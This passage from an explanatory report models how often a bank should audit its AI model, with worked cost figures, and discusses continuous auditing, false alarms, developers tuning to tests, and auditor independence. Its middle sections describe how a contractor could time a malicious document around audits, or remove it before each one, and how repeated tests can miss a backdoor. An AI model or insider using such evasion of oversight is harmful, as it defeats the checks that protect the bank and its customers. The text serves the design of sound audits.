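To find the best interval, the bank has to weigh the cost of audits against the harm they prevent. Let *A* be the cost of an audit, *r* the number of harmful changes a year, and *h* the harm that one undiscovered change would do in a year. If audits find everything, each change lasts *T*/2 on average, and the total yearly cost is

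*A*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*A*/(*rh*)).

In an invented example, an audit costs $50,000, two harmful changes occur each year, and each change causes harm at a rate of $400,000 a year. The best interval between audits is then √0.125 ≈ 0.35 years, or about 4.2 months.

| Interval | Audits, per year | Expected harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
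| 1 month | $600,000 | $33,000 | $633,000 |
| 3 months | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 4.2 months | $143,000 | $140,000 | $283,000 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 12 months | $50,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 |

Auditing every three or six months costs only 6% more than the minimum, so the bank doesn't need to find the exact best interval.

If monitoring promptly catches 60% of the harmful changes, only 0.8 a year are left for the audits to find. The best interval between audits rises to about 6.7 months, and the total cost falls to about $179,000. Monitoring is then worthwhile if it costs less than about $104,000 a year. If audits find only 80% of changes and there is no monitoring, the best interval shrinks to about 3.5 months.

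Reliability engineers use the same reasoning for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as an emergency pump. If a pump fails at random, on average λ times a year, and engineers test it every *T* years, it is out of order about λ*T*/2 of the time, as long as failures are rare. Balancing this downtime against the cost of testing gives the same kind of square root.

### Where the calculation fails

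The bank will rarely know *r* or *h* well. If it found two harmful changes last year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 a year. With the other figures unchanged, the best interval could be anything from about two months to a year. The count also leaves out changes that nobody found.

The formula for discovery time assumes that a second audit has an independent chance of finding what the first one missed. But a repeated test may miss the same backdoor every time. In that case, yearly audits would find 80% of changes, after six months on average, and never find the rest. Varying the methods therefore matters more here than auditing more often.

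Harm may not build up steadily either. An attacker who copies the customer database does most of the damage in an hour, and an audit three months later can't undo it. For this kind of harm the bank needs preventive controls, such as limits on what the assistant can read.

Many harmful changes also arrive with updates, whose dates are known. If half of them do and the bank's tests catch these before release, the regular audits have only one harmful change a year left to find, and the best interval rises to six months. The benefit of monitoring also depends on which changes it misses. If the 40% of changes that escape it are two and a half times as harmful as the average change, the best interval goes back to 4.2 months.

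Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that provide limited assurance in six to eight weeks. The time an audit takes adds to the delay before the bank learns of a problem.

The most serious difficulty is that attackers can choose when to act. A pump's failure doesn't depend on the inspection date, but a dishonest contractor may know when the auditors are coming. If the contractor plants a malicious document the day after an audit, it stays in the index for the full *T* instead of *T*/2. In the example, this reduces the best interval to three months. If the contractor also removes the document before each audit, auditors who check only the current index will never catch the contractor, however often they come.

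Unannounced audits make it harder for a contractor to time changes to avoid detection. If an audit is equally likely on any day, the average wait for the next one is always *T*, the average interval between audits, whatever the contractor does. But ordinary changes also take *T* to discover on average, twice as long as with a fixed schedule. The bank could keep its scheduled audits and add a few unannounced tests of the parts that insiders can alter. It should also keep a complete edit history that contractors can't erase, so that the auditor can find a document that was present only between audits.

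### Objections to continuous auditing

Continuous auditing would avoid much of this waiting. Gomez and colleagues see two main benefits for AI developers. Auditors learn of problems as they arise, and staff spend less time on requests for logs and interviews because software supplies the evidence. The drawbacks they list are the initial investment, the engineering work to maintain the system, the need for skills that many internal audit teams lack, and the security risk of collecting large amounts of sensitive data. They also repeat Minkkinen and colleagues' concern that someone has to audit the auditing tools. They consider continuous auditing the least mature option and recommend it mainly for system controls such as access and logging. They base this on reasoning and did not measure how well any of the options works.

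The cost is hard to justify for low-risk systems. If an undiscovered change to a tool that books meeting rooms would do $10,000 of harm a year instead of $400,000, the formula gives an interval of about 27 months. This happens to fall within the 24 to 36 months that Gomez and colleagues describe as common between internal audits of low-risk areas. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues raised the same concern, and one warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". About 84% of the 128 respondents supported reassessing systems continuously or after changes. But 40% had less than a year's experience of robustness assessment or auditing, so the survey is better evidence of what people in the field find reasonable than of what works.

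Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the bank runs 200 automated checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will receive about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. People who investigate hundreds of false alarms may start closing alerts unread. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave a manageable 73 a year, but the checks would usually miss more real problems. Owotogbe and colleagues want people to verify an alert before treating it as evidence that a system has become less robust. The bank can also link each check to an audit finding and remove any check whose failure no one would act on.

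Another objection is that developers will tune the system to tests they see every day. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest adding distinctive "canary" data to the test set. If a later model can reproduce this data, someone has probably trained it on the tests. However, hidden tests run out as audits reveal them. An auditor who has 1,000 unused attacks and reveals 200 at each audit has enough for five audits, which will last five years if audits are yearly but 15 months if they are quarterly. More frequent audits therefore need a larger budget for inventing attacks. The auditor can measure tuning by comparing old and new attacks of similar difficulty. If 1% of the old attacks succeed and 6% of the new ones do, the old score is a poor measure of security.

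Auditors who work with a company all year may also become less independent. They get to know its engineers, help repair its monitoring and come to depend on its fees. Under ETSI's specification, the audited company leads the work of turning requirements into metrics and runs the measurements. An outside auditor may have to formally accept the metrics, but the company still has considerable influence over what gets measured because it writes the first draft.

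Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' pay never depend on the result, that audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is a common warning sign. There are so few leading AI developers that their auditors may struggle to keep each client below that share.

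The bank can avoid some of these problems by having its own staff run the continuous checks while the outside auditor approves the metrics, keeps the hidden attacks, chooses the dates of the unannounced tests and recalculates a sample of the bank's results from the original logs.
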